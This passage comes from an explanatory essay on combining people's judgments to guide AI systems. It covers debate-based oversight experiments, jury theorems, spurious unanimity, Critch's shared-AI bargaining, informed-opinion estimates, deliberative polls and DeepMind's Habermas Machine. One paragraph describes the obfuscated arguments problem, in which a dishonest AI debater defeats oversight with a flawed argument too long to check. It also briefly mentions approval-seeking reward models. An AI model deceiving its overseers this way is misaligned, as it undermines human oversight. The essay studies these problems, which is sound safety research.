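These judges had help that many raters would lack, because the debaters could quote the story and the system marked which quotations were genuine. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to subjects such as mathematics and programming. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but it clearly beat letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. Otherwise the results were mixed. This suggests that debate is better at giving judges facts they lack than at helping judges who cannot follow the reasoning.

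Barnes and Christiano described how a dishonest debater can exploit the limits of a judge, and sometimes of an opponent, in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020). The dishonest debater presents a flawed argument with so many steps that neither debater can find the mistake. The honest debater can say that the conclusion is wrong but cannot point to the faulty step, and the judge has no good way to tell the flawed argument from a long, honest one.

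The judges in the story experiments were only uninformed, whereas *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) recruited people who already had strong views about COVID-19 and climate change, some mainstream and some sceptical. Participants assessed factual claims after talking either to two AIs on opposite sides or to a single AI adviser. Debate improved accuracy by 4 to 10 per cent over the single adviser, depending on the subject. On COVID-19, people with mainstream beliefs gained up to 15.2 per cent, while sceptics who had started out wrong gained 4.7 per cent.

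Debate therefore helped least where the original error was greatest. The sceptics did move towards the evidence. But judges decide who has won a debate using beliefs they already hold, such as which institutions to trust, and if those beliefs are wrong, the better-supported argument can lose. A developer who trains a system on these verdicts has to choose the judges, and that choice depends on a view about who is likely to be right.

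## Combining the preferences of people who are wrong or disagree about the facts

A developer could try to avoid choosing the judges by asking as many people as possible and hoping their mistakes cancel out. Reward models already work partly this way, since developers fit them to the judgments of many raters. Pooling removes some kinds of error but makes others worse. Another problem with pooling is that people who disagree about the facts can all want the same harmful thing.

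### When a majority is more reliable than its members

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet worked out how often a majority vote finds the right answer to a question with two possible answers. He assumed that each voter has the same chance $p$ of being right and that errors are independent, so that one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. With an odd number of voters $n$, the majority is right with probability

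$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

The sum is the probability that more than half of the voters are right. According to *Condorcet's jury theorem*, this probability rises towards 1 as the group grows if $p$ is above one half. If $p$ is below one half, the probability falls towards 0, and the best jury is a single person.

| Each person's chance of being right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 101 | Majority of 1,001 |
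|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 42.5% | 16% | under 0.1% |
| 55% | 57.5% | 84% | over 99.9% |

Suppose a common misconception leads 55 per cent of raters to prefer the wrong answer to a medical question. Hiring more raters then makes the reward model more likely to score the wrong answer higher.

Real people's errors are rarely independent, because people share sources. Suppose the voters all read a newspaper that is right about 70 per cent of questions. When it is right, each reader has a 70 per cent chance of being right, and when it is wrong, that chance falls to 20 per cent. Each reader is then right 55 per cent of the time, as in the table's second row. But in a large group of these readers, the majority is right only when the newspaper is, so the majority's accuracy stays at about 70 per cent whether 101 people vote or 1,001.

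A shared source can also make a group's majority vote right more often than not, even when each member is usually wrong. If a newspaper is right 60 per cent of the time, and its readers are right 65 per cent of the time when it is right and 15 per cent when it is wrong, each reader is right only 45 per cent of the time. But a majority vote among many readers is right about 60 per cent of the time, because their errors are concentrated on the questions the newspaper gets wrong. If millions of people came to rely on the same chatbot for facts, a majority vote among them might be only about as accurate as the chatbot.

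Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, argue that the assumptions of independence and competence are in tension. On questions the newspaper gets wrong, for example, its readers' remaining errors may well be independent, but the readers do much worse than chance. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that the supposed infallibility of huge groups comes from unjustified assumptions, though they defend the more modest claim that larger groups are more reliable.

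### Agreement for incompatible reasons

The jury theorem is about questions of fact, but people usually tell an AI what they want done, and what they want depends on their goals as well as their beliefs. If everyone wants the same thing, doing it might seem safe. According to what economists call the *Pareto principle*, a society should prefer one option to another if every member does.

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Mongin (2015) objects that people may agree on an action only because they hold incompatible beliefs about what it will do, which he calls *spurious unanimity*. In his example, an international organisation offers to build a bridge between a poor, traditional country and its fast-modernising neighbour. Some of the poor country's people want the old way of life to disappear and expect the bridge to bring a flood of foreign goods and techniques.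 The others treasure that way of life and expect only a little extra convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but one group will be disappointed. Mongin thinks their agreement gives the organisation no reason either to build the bridge or to refuse.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give a deadlier example. Two gentlemen agree to fight a duel at dawn, although either can back down. Suppose that winning is worth 1 to each man, losing (fatally) −2 and not fighting 0. (The original example puts losing at −5.) Each man thinks he has an 85 per cent chance of winning, so each expects

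$$0.85 \times 1 + 0.15 \times (-2) = 0.55$$

Both therefore want the duel. But only one of them can win, so their chances should add up to 100 per cent, and theirs add up to 170. If $r$ is any single probability that the first man wins, their expected payoffs sum to

$$[r - 2(1-r)] + [(1-r) - 2r] = -1$$

| Belief used | First man expects | Second man expects | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each man's own | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
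| First man wins with 85% | 0.55 | −1.55 | −1 |
| First man wins with 50% | −0.50 | −0.50 | −1 |
| First man wins with 15% | −1.55 | 0.55 | −1 |

Whatever the true odds are, at least one man has a negative expected payoff.

An AI that grants whatever everyone prefers would arrange the duel, because each man expects 0.55 from fighting and 0 from not fighting, and nobody objects. It would do so even if it knew that the men were evenly matched, because it aims to satisfy their preferences regardless of what happens to them. Over a thousand such duels, the men would together expect to gain 1,100 but would on average lose 1,000.

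Gilboa and colleagues argue only that the men's agreement is no reason for society to favour the duel, not that society should forbid it. The men's consent is also a weaker argument than usual for letting them fight. *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) points out that the libertarian case for leaving people alone applies when their choices don't hurt others. By his own estimate, each duellist gains 0.55 and leaves his opponent 1.55 worse off.

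An AI could find spurious agreements like the duel without waiting for people to propose them. Mongin shows that, on standard assumptions, any two people whose probabilities differ and who disagree about which of two outcomes is better have infinitely many spurious agreements available. Suppose one person puts the chance of rain at 60 per cent and another at 50. They could bet on whether two things will both happen, that it rains and that someone draws a red ball from a bag of ten red balls and one white. The first person puts the chance of both at about 55 per cent and the second at about 45, so both want to bet at even odds. The more thoroughly an AI searches for options that everyone prefers, the more such bets it will find.

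### Respecting agreement only where beliefs agree

Mongin proved in 1995 that the obvious design for an AI that combines people's preferences is impossible in general. The AI would rank acts by expected utility, with one set of probabilities and one set of utilities, and would never go against a unanimous preference (the Pareto principle). If people's beliefs and tastes differ enough, such an AI must copy one person's probabilities or one person's utilities. Under a slightly stronger version of the Pareto principle, it cannot exist at all.

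Gilboa and colleagues weaken the principle to avoid this result. Their rule applies only to options whose outcomes depend on events that everyone considers equally likely. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, society must be too. They prove that an observer who ranks acts by expected utility obeys this rule exactly when it combines beliefs and utilities separately:

$$p_0(s) = \sum_i v_i\, p_i(s), \qquad u_0(x) = \sum_i w_i\, u_i(x)$$

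Here $p_0$ and $u_0$ are society's probabilities and utilities, $p_i$ and $u_i$ are person $i$'s, and the belief weights $v_i$ add up to one. With equal weights, society gives each duellist a 50 per cent chance of winning. It values either man's victory at −0.5, the average of 1 and −2, so it prefers no duel.

The theorem doesn't determine how much weight each person's beliefs deserve, and an average can still be badly wrong. In the earlier example, a supplement helps up to five units and then does harm. Suppose nine people are 90 per cent sure that more is always better, and a pharmacologist knows that it isn't. The average belief across all ten is 81 per cent. This makes the best dose seem to be about 26 units, which has a true value of about −43. Giving the pharmacologist more weight would help, but someone would have to know to trust her.

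Without her the average would be worse still, because averaging cannot produce a belief outside the range that people already hold. Danan and colleagues (2016) instead required society to respect unanimous preferences where people's tastes agree, and let each person hold a set of probabilities rather than a single one. According to *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025), their result is that every belief in society's set must again be a weighted sum of individual beliefs. Neither rule can therefore correct an error that everyone shares.

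Even when people agree on a probability, it may be the wrong one to use. Mongin describes two people who each draw a ball from an urn, look at it privately and put it back. Suppose that one ball in ten is white. An observer asks each person how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls between them, counting zero as even. Anyone who drew a white ball will say 10 per cent, because the total is even only if the other person drew one too. If both say 10 per cent, the average of their answers is also 10 per cent. But the observer can infer that both drew white balls, so the total is certain to be even.

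*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) uses this kind of case, which Mongin and Pivato call "complementary ignorance", to criticize the rule that Gilboa and colleagues propose. Under the rule, society would follow an agreement that exists only because each person lacks what the other knows. If the two people in Mongin's example heard each other's answers, they would both see that the number was even. This is one reason to let people talk before recording their views.

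### Judging outcomes under every reasonable belief

Brunnermeier and colleagues avoid choosing weights for people's beliefs. They describe a bet between two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, about the filling of a pillow. Joe was 90 per cent sure it was natural, and Bob was 90 per cent sure it was artificial. The loser would pay the winner $100, and the winner would spend $50 replacing the pillow, which they had to cut open to settle the bet. Each man expected to make $35, but the $100 would only pass from one to the other, so together they were certain to lose $50.

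Their test treats every weighted average of people's beliefs as reasonable. An option is worse than another if its total expected utility is lower under all of those beliefs. By this test, the pillow bet is worse than no bet, and the duel is worse than peace if both men's lives count equally. No one has to decide who is right about the pillow or who is the better shot. But if society cared three times as much about the first man, the duel would look slightly better than peace under his own belief, and the test would not rank either option above the other.

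The test can also be inconclusive when the total depends on the facts. Suppose Bob had been 90 per cent sure that the pillow was poisonous, and that discovering the poison would benefit society by $100 and save the cost of a replacement. Joe's belief would then imply an average loss of $35 from cutting the pillow open, and Bob's an average gain of $85. Brunnermeier and colleagues advise a planner not to intervene in such cases.

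They accept that their test is paternalistic, because it ignores what people prefer on their own beliefs. They limit this by requiring the planner to know that some people's beliefs are distorted and that they aren't, for example, just betting for fun. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes a more cautious rule, *no-betting Pareto*. It ranks one option above another only if everyone prefers it and some shared belief could justify that preference for everyone. The duel fails this test because each man would need more than a two-thirds chance of winning to prefer it, and no shared belief can give both men those odds. But the rule doesn't rank peace above the duel either, because both men want to fight.

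Brunnermeier and colleagues also acknowledge that their test can miss mistakes that everyone shares. If all of an AI's users believe that more of a supplement is better, an overdose looks beneficial under every average of their beliefs. A partial exception arises when drivers agree on the average accident rate but each believes that accidents happen to other people. The test then counts only beliefs that match the agreed average, so it can support a law requiring seat belts.

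### Using the AI's own beliefs

An AI could instead judge every option by its own beliefs. Much of the economic literature takes the same approach by assuming that a planner knows the true probabilities. Brunnermeier and colleagues object that real planners often find it as hard as anyone else to tell which belief is right.

An AI may sometimes do better than an average of its users' beliefs, as in the earlier case of the system that supplies five units of the supplement instead of twenty. If all of its users want twenty, no average of their beliefs would recommend five. But if the AI is wrong, it makes the same mistake for everybody at once. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) examines how a planner should choose among conflicting beliefs when it worries that they are all distorted. An AI should also account for the possibility that its own beliefs are distorted.

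The AI's knowledge therefore matters most when people share an error. It can reject the duel without judging who would win. But two parties deciding whether to hand power to a joint AI may dislike a system that overrules their beliefs, and each may prefer to build its own.

### Giving more weight to the better predictor

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, asks what policy two parties would choose for a shared AI if each judged it by their own beliefs. He looks for *Pareto optimal* policies, meaning those where no other policy would give one party more, by that party's own beliefs, without giving the other less. He assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree.

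In his example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values no cake at 0, half at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that it will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects

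$$0.9 \times 30 + 0.1 \times 0 = 27$$

Alice and Bob both prefer the bet. A robot that gives their utilities fixed weights can't carry it out, because it has no reason to treat a red cake differently from a green one. Depending on the weights, it gives the whole cake to Alice, gives it all to Bob or splits it equally between them.

Critch proves that a policy is Pareto optimal only if the weights change as the AI observes the world. Let $o$ be everything it has observed so far, and let $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ be the probabilities that the parties' original beliefs gave to those observations. For some starting weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the AI must choose the act $a$ that maximises

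$$w_1\,p_1(o)\,V_1(a \mid o) + w_2\,p_2(o)\,V_2(a \mid o)$$

Here $V_1(a \mid o)$ is the utility the first party expects from $a$, given its own beliefs updated on the observations, and $V_2$ is the same for the second party. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 13.5, halving it scores 10 and giving it all to Bob scores 1.5. If the parties had the same beliefs, their relative weights would never change, and the formula would reduce to John Harsanyi's older rule, which maximises a fixed weighted sum of utilities.

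The cake bet resembles the duel. Whatever colour the cake turns out to be, the bet produces a total utility of 30 and halving the cake produces 40, because the second half is worth only 10 to someone who already has the first. Brunnermeier's test would therefore reject the bet that Critch's theorem supports. If both halves were worth the same, the bet would only move cake from one person to the other.

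### Correcting ignorance or penalising it

The shift in weight can become extreme. Suppose a household robot starts by weighting Alice and Bob equally. Alice is certain that each parcel has an 80 per cent chance of arriving on time, and Bob is certain that it has a 50 per cent chance. After ten deliveries, eight of them on time, Alice has 87 per cent of the weight. After twenty, with sixteen on time, she has 98 per cent. The robot now gives almost no weight to Bob's preferences, even on unrelated matters such as dinner, because he was wrong about the deliveries.

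This doesn't correct Bob's ignorance. The robot learns that Alice predicts better, but it still uses Bob's own beliefs to work out what is good for him. Those beliefs may improve as evidence comes in, if he allowed for being wrong. But if he is certain that more of a supplement is always better, no evidence will change his mind. The robot will give him less and less influence, but to the extent that he still has any, it will get him more of the supplement.

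Critch defends the policy on the grounds that both parties would want it in advance. He hopes that such bargains could make a shared AI attractive enough to stop rival nations from racing to build separate ones, and preventing that race might justify some waste. He doesn't claim that Pareto optimality is enough for a fair deal, since a policy that ignores one party completely can also satisfy it. But Bob agrees to the bet only because he expects to win, just as each duellist agrees to fight only because he expects to win. This spurious unanimity doesn't justify holding a duel, and it is also a poor reason to take away someone's influence over an AI.

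The losing party may also refuse to accept the result. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) extends the argument to contracts and notes that these deals work only if the parties still uphold them after the bets are settled. A government that has lost most of its influence over a powerful AI has a motive to break the agreement. Critch adds that parties may misreport their beliefs to get a better deal.

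His theorem also assumes that the parties have finished learning from each other. If Alice knows that Bob has seen evidence she hasn't, she should want to see it before she bets against him, and Critch suggests that she might give up some of her weight in exchange. Brunnermeier and colleagues cite a result in economics that rational people who start from the same beliefs can't knowingly go on disagreeing just because they have different information. So if Alice and Bob pool their evidence before they choose the robot's policy, they may have no disagreement left to bet on.

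## Deliberation and estimates of informed public opinion

A whole country can't pool its evidence as quickly as two people can, and most of its citizens have little reason to try. One person among millions is unlikely to change anything by studying a policy in depth, so they may sensibly spend the time on something else. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea, called *rational ignorance*, to explain why most people know little about complex political issues. A developer who surveys the public about how an AI should behave will likewise collect many opinions from people who have never looked into the question.

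Researchers have two main ways of finding out what a public would want if it knew more. The cheaper one is to estimate statistically, from the survey answers of well-informed people, how everyone else would answer with the same knowledge. The other is *deliberation*, in which a sample of the public receives balanced information and discusses it before recording its views. Both methods start from real people's answers, whereas in Yudkowsky's extrapolation, an AI imagines better-informed people.

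### Estimating what an informed public would think

Suppose a town is considering a higher property tax. (The numbers are invented.) Thirty per cent of its homeowners know the town's finances well, and 40 per cent of these support the rise. Among the other homeowners, 60 per cent support it. An ordinary poll of homeowners would find support of

$$0.3 \times 40\% + 0.7 \times 60\% = 54\%$$

If the less-informed homeowners would think like the well-informed ones once they knew as much, support among homeowners would be 40 per cent. A researcher can repeat the calculation for renters and other groups, then weight the results by group size to estimate the town's *enlightened preferences*.

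The calculation compares homeowners with other homeowners because some groups know more about politics than others. Otherwise, the estimate would give more weight to the groups that know most. In *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003), Althaus applied the method to American opinion surveys, which other scholars had defended as a good guide for governments. He found that ignorance can make the public look more progressive on some issues, and more conservative on others, than it would if everyone were well informed.

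Larry Bartels made one of the best-known estimates in *Uninformed Votes*, his 1996 study of the six US presidential elections from 1972 to 1992.

1. He took surveys from the American National Election Study, whose interviewers ask people how they voted and record their age, education, income and other characteristics. The interviewers also rate how much each person seems to know about politics.
2. He turned the rating into a score $W_i$ between 0 (uninformed) and 1 (fully informed), and fitted a model in which each characteristic can affect the votes of informed and uninformed people differently.
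3. He used the model to predict how each person would have voted with a score of 1 and the same characteristics.
4. He compared these predictions with people's actual votes, first person by person and then for the whole electorate.

The model in the second step is

$$P_i = \Phi\Big(W_i \sum_k \alpha_k D_{ik} + (1-W_i)\sum_k \beta_k D_{ik}\Big)$$

$P_i$ is the probability that person $i$ votes for a particular candidate, and $D_{ik}$ is that person's value for characteristic $k$. The weights $\alpha_k$ describe how the characteristics affect fully informed people's votes, and the weights $\beta_k$ do the same for uninformed people. $\Phi$ turns the sum into a probability. Setting $W_i = 1$ removes the $\beta_k$ terms, so the prediction for a poorly informed farmer uses only the $\alpha_k$ weights for fully informed people.

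Bartels was testing two reasons for thinking that ignorance does little harm. Voters may manage with shortcuts, and their individual mistakes might cancel out in a large electorate. As an example of a shortcut, the political scientist Samuel Popkin argued that familiarity with a group's culture is an easy test of whether a politician can relate to its concerns. President Ford showed his unfamiliarity when he tried to eat a tamale without taking off its cornhusk wrapper. In *How smart is the American voter?*, Bartels asks whether this test is reliable. He doubts that anyone knows whether Mexican American voters would have been right to conclude that Ford cared less about them than his rival Ronald Reagan did.

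The estimates counted against both. On average, a voter's probability of choosing a candidate differed by about 10 percentage points from the prediction for the same voter if fully informed. Bartels later described actual votes as falling about halfway between informed choices and coin flips. Many of the differences cancelled out across the electorate, but sitting presidents still did almost 5 points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democratic candidates almost 2 points better. Researchers who later extended the method to include turnout found less distortion. More knowledge mainly made people more likely to vote and firmer in the choice they already leaned towards, and the few changes of vote largely cancelled out.

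### Whether knowledge makes the difference

These estimates are meant to improve people's beliefs $p$ without changing their ends $u$. They do so only if well-informed and poorly informed people with the same background want the same things. Suppose the well-informed homeowners in the town also own the most expensive houses, and oppose the tax rise because they would pay the most. A homeowner with a cheap house could learn everything about the town's finances and still support it. The estimate of 40 per cent would then describe what richer people want.

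A researcher can control for the value of people's houses, but not for every trait that goes with political knowledge. In *Erikson, Althaus, and Why I'm Grateful to be in Econ*, Caplan reports that the political scientist Robert Erikson was unconvinced by Althaus's estimates for several reasons. Caplan finds them persuasive because the differences between more and less informed people remain after Althaus controls for a long list of other influences. Althaus estimates that a fully informed electorate would be more favourable to free markets. This could be because of what people learn from economics, or because people who follow politics may be better off than the model allows for. The survey answers fit both explanations.

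Values can also change the direction in which knowledge moves people's opinions. Better-informed Americans were much more likely to criticise the 2001 tax cut, which suggested that its popularity rested on ignorance. Other political scientists reanalysed the data and found this pattern among liberals but not conservatives. A model that applies the average effect of knowledge to everyone would therefore wrongly predict that many conservatives would change their minds if they were better informed.

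Experiments avoid much of this problem because researchers decide at random who receives a fact, so the two groups are otherwise alike. Gilens (2001), in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, combined ordinary surveys with such experiments. He found that particular facts, such as whether crime was rising or how much of the federal budget went to foreign aid, significantly influenced people's political judgments, and that many Americans held views they would not have held if they had known these facts.

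Gilens also found that measures of general political knowledge don't capture this effect well. Someone can know which party controls the Senate and still believe that crime is rising when it is falling. The new facts had the most influence on people who already knew a lot about politics, perhaps because they could see what the facts implied. This is a serious problem for the statistical method, which models its "fully informed" citizen on the best-informed people in the survey. If they are wrong about crime too, setting everyone's score to 1 attributes their mistake to the whole electorate.

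### How a deliberative poll works

A *deliberative poll* brings in information that nobody in the sample may have had. James Fishkin of Stanford University and his colleagues have run such polls in many countries. The full version goes in this order:

1. The organisers recruit a random sample of the public, balanced so that it resembles the whole population, and often a second sample as a control group.
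2. Both groups answer a survey before anyone has seen any material from the project.
3. The participants receive a briefing that sets out arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee whose members disagree about the issues checks it for balance and accuracy.
4. The participants gather, usually for a long weekend, and discuss the proposals in small groups that the organisers have put together at random. A trained moderator works through the competing arguments without revealing an opinion.
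5. Each group agrees on questions and puts them to panels of experts who hold different views.
6. The participants answer the original survey again in private. The control group also answers it again, without having seen the briefing or taken part in the discussions.

The groups don't try to reach a decision. Any consensus appears only in the private answers, so nobody has to vote in front of the others.

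In September 2019 the organisers held a poll of this kind, called America in One Room, at a hotel in Dallas. They recruited 526 registered voters from across the United States, all but three of whom finished, and a control group of 844. Over four days the participants discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13. They rated 47 proposals before and after the discussions, from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

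The table gives the average ratings for six of the proposals.

| Proposal | Democrats before | Democrats after | Republicans before | Republicans after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep protecting people whose parents brought them to the US illegally as children | 8.74 | 9.25 | 4.64 | 6.11 |
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return legally | 3.3 | 2.44 | 7.9 | 5.32 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.16 | 8.56 | 4.24 | 6.15 |
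| Raise the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour | 8.31 | 6.34 | 3.26 | 2.57 |
| Give every newborn child a government bond that grows until they are 18 | 6.82 | 3.51 | 2.68 | 1.35 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal of spending on infrastructure and renewable energy | 8.1 | 7.94 | 3.5 | 2.96 |

Some of these changes are very large for one weekend. Republican support for sending undocumented immigrants home first fell from 79 to 40 per cent, and Democratic support for the children's bond fell from 62 to 21 per cent, while the control group hardly changed.

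Fishkin and colleagues focused mainly on 26 proposals that sharply divided the parties, with at least 15 per cent of each party at opposite ends of the scale. The parties' averages moved closer together on 22 of them. People who started at 0 or 10 moved inwards on all 26. Chance would produce some of that movement, because someone at the end of a scale can only move inwards, but the change was significantly larger than in the control group. Participants also felt warmer towards the other party, by 13 points out of 100 among Democrats and 14 among Republicans.

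Less division doesn't necessarily mean fewer mistakes, because two parties can draw together by learning the truth, by adopting the same error or by coming to care about the same people. Fishkin and colleagues measured knowledge gains too, but they report them in an appendix, and their main results concern opinions and feelings. They give mixed reasons for particular changes in opinion. Democrats became less supportive of a $15 minimum wage partly because they heard that $15 is worth more in some parts of the country than in others, which is a fact relevant to the policy's effects. In the discussions of immigration, many participants talked about undocumented relatives or acquaintances. This may have corrected other participants' false beliefs about who such immigrants are, or it may have made them more sympathetic without changing any belief. To tell which happened, the organisers would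 need to link each person's change of opinion to what that person had learned.

### Whether the facts or the talking changed people's minds

America in One Room compared people who went through the whole process with people who went through none of it, so it can't show how much of the change in opinion came from the briefing, the experts or the conversations. Fishkin and colleagues think the conversations are essential. They cite earlier deliberative polls that separated the parts and found little or no change of opinion among people who received only the information. They also cite experiments in which partisans who read unwelcome facts came to hold their views more strongly.

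In the randomised experiments by Gilens, by contrast, bare facts did change people's views. GPT-4 Turbo also reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory, although it did so through conversations, not leaflets. The two sets of findings may be compatible. A single surprising fact about crime bears directly on a question about crime, while a long briefing with good arguments on both sides may teach readers a lot but leave their views roughly unchanged. Some people who receive a briefing at home also won't read it closely, whereas those who have to discuss it would find it awkward to arrive unprepared.

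Fishkin and colleagues suggest that discussion could also help by changing how people reason. People reason to defend a position they already hold, but they become more concerned with accuracy when they expect to justify their judgments to others or think those judgments will have consequences. Both conditions hold in a group of 13 choosing questions for experts, but usually neither does in a country of millions.

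If that is right, discussion makes people use information they would otherwise ignore, and a developer who wants informed opinions can't replace the weekend with a cheaper fact sheet. A fact sheet may be enough for a narrow question where most of the error comes from one false belief.

### When discussion makes errors worse

Ten people might all think that larger doses of a supplement are better, each for a different reason. If they meet to discuss it, each will hear nine new arguments for a larger dose and none against, and will see that sensible people agree. They will probably leave favoring a larger dose than they did before.

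This is *group polarisation*, the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme after talking to one another. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls it a law, and Fishkin and colleagues respond to the two causes he gives for it. The first is an unbalanced pool of arguments, and the briefing, the moderators and the random mixing of the groups are meant to supply the missing ones. The second is social comparison, in which people shift their position to keep up with those around them. Private answers reduce that pressure because nobody in the group learns what anyone else finally decided.

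The results support this reply for the polarised proposals, where the parties moved closer together. They are less clear for the other 21, where the parties moved significantly closer on only five. This fits Fishkin and colleagues' view that deliberation reduces polarisation where people start with one-sided arguments, rather than everywhere. Mixing people at random also wouldn't help the ten supplement users if everyone else in the country shared their belief and no expert on the panel knew better.

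### Who writes the briefing

The organisers of a deliberative poll choose the topics, the proposals and the experts, and write the briefing that participants read. An organiser who wanted a particular answer could make it much more likely by choosing which arguments to include. Comparing participants with the control group, whose members never see the briefing, would not expose this, because a slanted briefing and a fair one could both produce a large difference between the groups.

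America in One Room had several safeguards against bias. Experts with opposing views and the advisory committee checked the briefing material, which didn't link proposals to candidates or parties, and the groups could send questions to neutral fact checkers. More than 90 per cent of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. Opinions shifted to the left on four of the five subjects and to the right on the economy. One wouldn't expect this mix from organisers pushing a party line, though it doesn't rule out a slant on a single subject.

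A balanced briefing can mislead when the question is already settled. The best arguments for and against a wealth tax help people who disagree about fairness and the economy, but giving equal space to both sides of the claim that antibiotics cure colds would misinform readers. The committee therefore has to decide first which questions are open, and it won't catch a false belief that all its members share. A more direct test of the briefing would be to give half the participants one written by a different committee and see whether both halves reach the same conclusions.

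### What is left after ten months

The organisers of America in One Room surveyed the participants again in July 2020. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) combined the answers on the 26 polarised proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

| Subject | Before | After the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
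| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |

Most of the change in opinion had faded, except on health care. Less than a third of the original shift remained on immigration, and about a sixth on foreign policy. When Fishkin and colleagues compared the participants with the control group, the long-term effects seemed to disappear altogether.

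They reply that this needn't matter for public consultation, which aims to learn what people think when they have just weighed the arguments. One might likewise want a juror's verdict at the end of the trial rather than months later. Afterwards memories fade, and people return to their usual friends and news sources, in this case during an unusually bitter election campaign. Some effects did last. A year later, participants differed significantly from the control group in how they intended to vote, whether they voted, and how they voted, which the researchers attribute to greater political engagement.

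The comparison with a juror works if people went back to their old opinions because they forgot what they had learned. Their answers from the end of the weekend would then still be the better-informed ones. But a lot happened between September 2019 and July 2020, including the start of a pandemic, and some participants may have changed their minds for good reasons. Opinions alone don't show why people changed their minds, but repeating factual questions in each survey would help, since people who had forgotten would give wrong answers. The difference matters to anyone who trains an AI on the results, because the system would keep acting on judgments that most of the people consulted no longer hold. The AI would not do what those people want, and whether they were right to object could depend on why they changed their minds.

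### The Habermas Machine

Gathering people in a hotel for a weekend of deliberation is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to use AI to run discussions. A team mostly at Google DeepMind built a system that writes statements a divided group can agree on. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who argued that rational people will come to agree if they deliberate under ideal conditions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of the system with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

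A group usually had five members, who never spoke to one another. Each member privately wrote a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and the system then drafted statements for the whole group. The system had two parts, both built on the language model Chinchilla. One wrote many candidate statements, and the other, a reward model, used each member's opinion to predict how that member would rank them. The system held a simulated election with these predicted rankings and put forward the winners. The members then ranked the winning statements themselves, criticised the one that came first, and ranked a revised set. A round took about 15 minutes.

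Tessler and colleagues compared the system with people by picking one member of each of 75 groups at random to act as mediator. They trained these mediators and promised them a bonus for every statement the group preferred. The groups still preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time, a modest lead over amateurs who didn't get a round of criticism.

Agreement within the groups also rose, by about eight points on average. A group's score was the larger side's percentage share minus the smaller side's, so a group split three to two scored 20 and a unanimous one 100. In the first set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Agreement didn't change among another 372 people who read and rated one another's opinions but saw no group statement designed to suit everyone.

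The system's first drafts gave minority opinions about the same weight as their share of the group, 29 per cent. After the members criticised the drafts, the weight rose to 36 per cent. Opinions still moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

Tessler and colleagues state that the system can't check facts, and that ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement. If all five members believe that antibiotics cure colds, the candidate statement that includes this claim will win every ranking. The reward model is trained to predict approval, which was also the problem with the GPT-4o update, but here the approval comes from a whole group instead of one user.

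A well-worded statement may even hide a factual disagreement. Everyone in Mongin's example could accept "We support the bridge because of what it will do for our community", although they expect opposite things from the bridge. A mediator would uncover the disagreement by asking each side what it expected the bridge to do, but the resulting statement would probably get a lower rating.

The team also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks and discussed nine questions. Unlike most citizens' assemblies, this one included no fact-finding or expert testimony. Support still rose from 60 to 75 per cent for reducing the number of people in prison, and from 39 to 51 per cent for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country. Opinions on Brexit did not change. Tessler and colleagues found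 no sign that bias in the machine's statements explained the shifts.

These results help to interpret America in One Room. In both cases people became more welcoming to refugees or asylum seekers, but only the Americans had a briefing and experts. This suggests that hearing other people's reasons can produce such a shift without new facts from outside. British support for raising the minimum wage rose from 77 to 85 per cent, whereas support for the $15 proposal fell in both American parties after participants heard about its cost and uneven effects. The countries and proposals differ too much for a firm conclusion, since $15 would have more than doubled the federal minimum. But the pattern is consistent with information mattering most where people agree on the aim and are mistaken about the cost.

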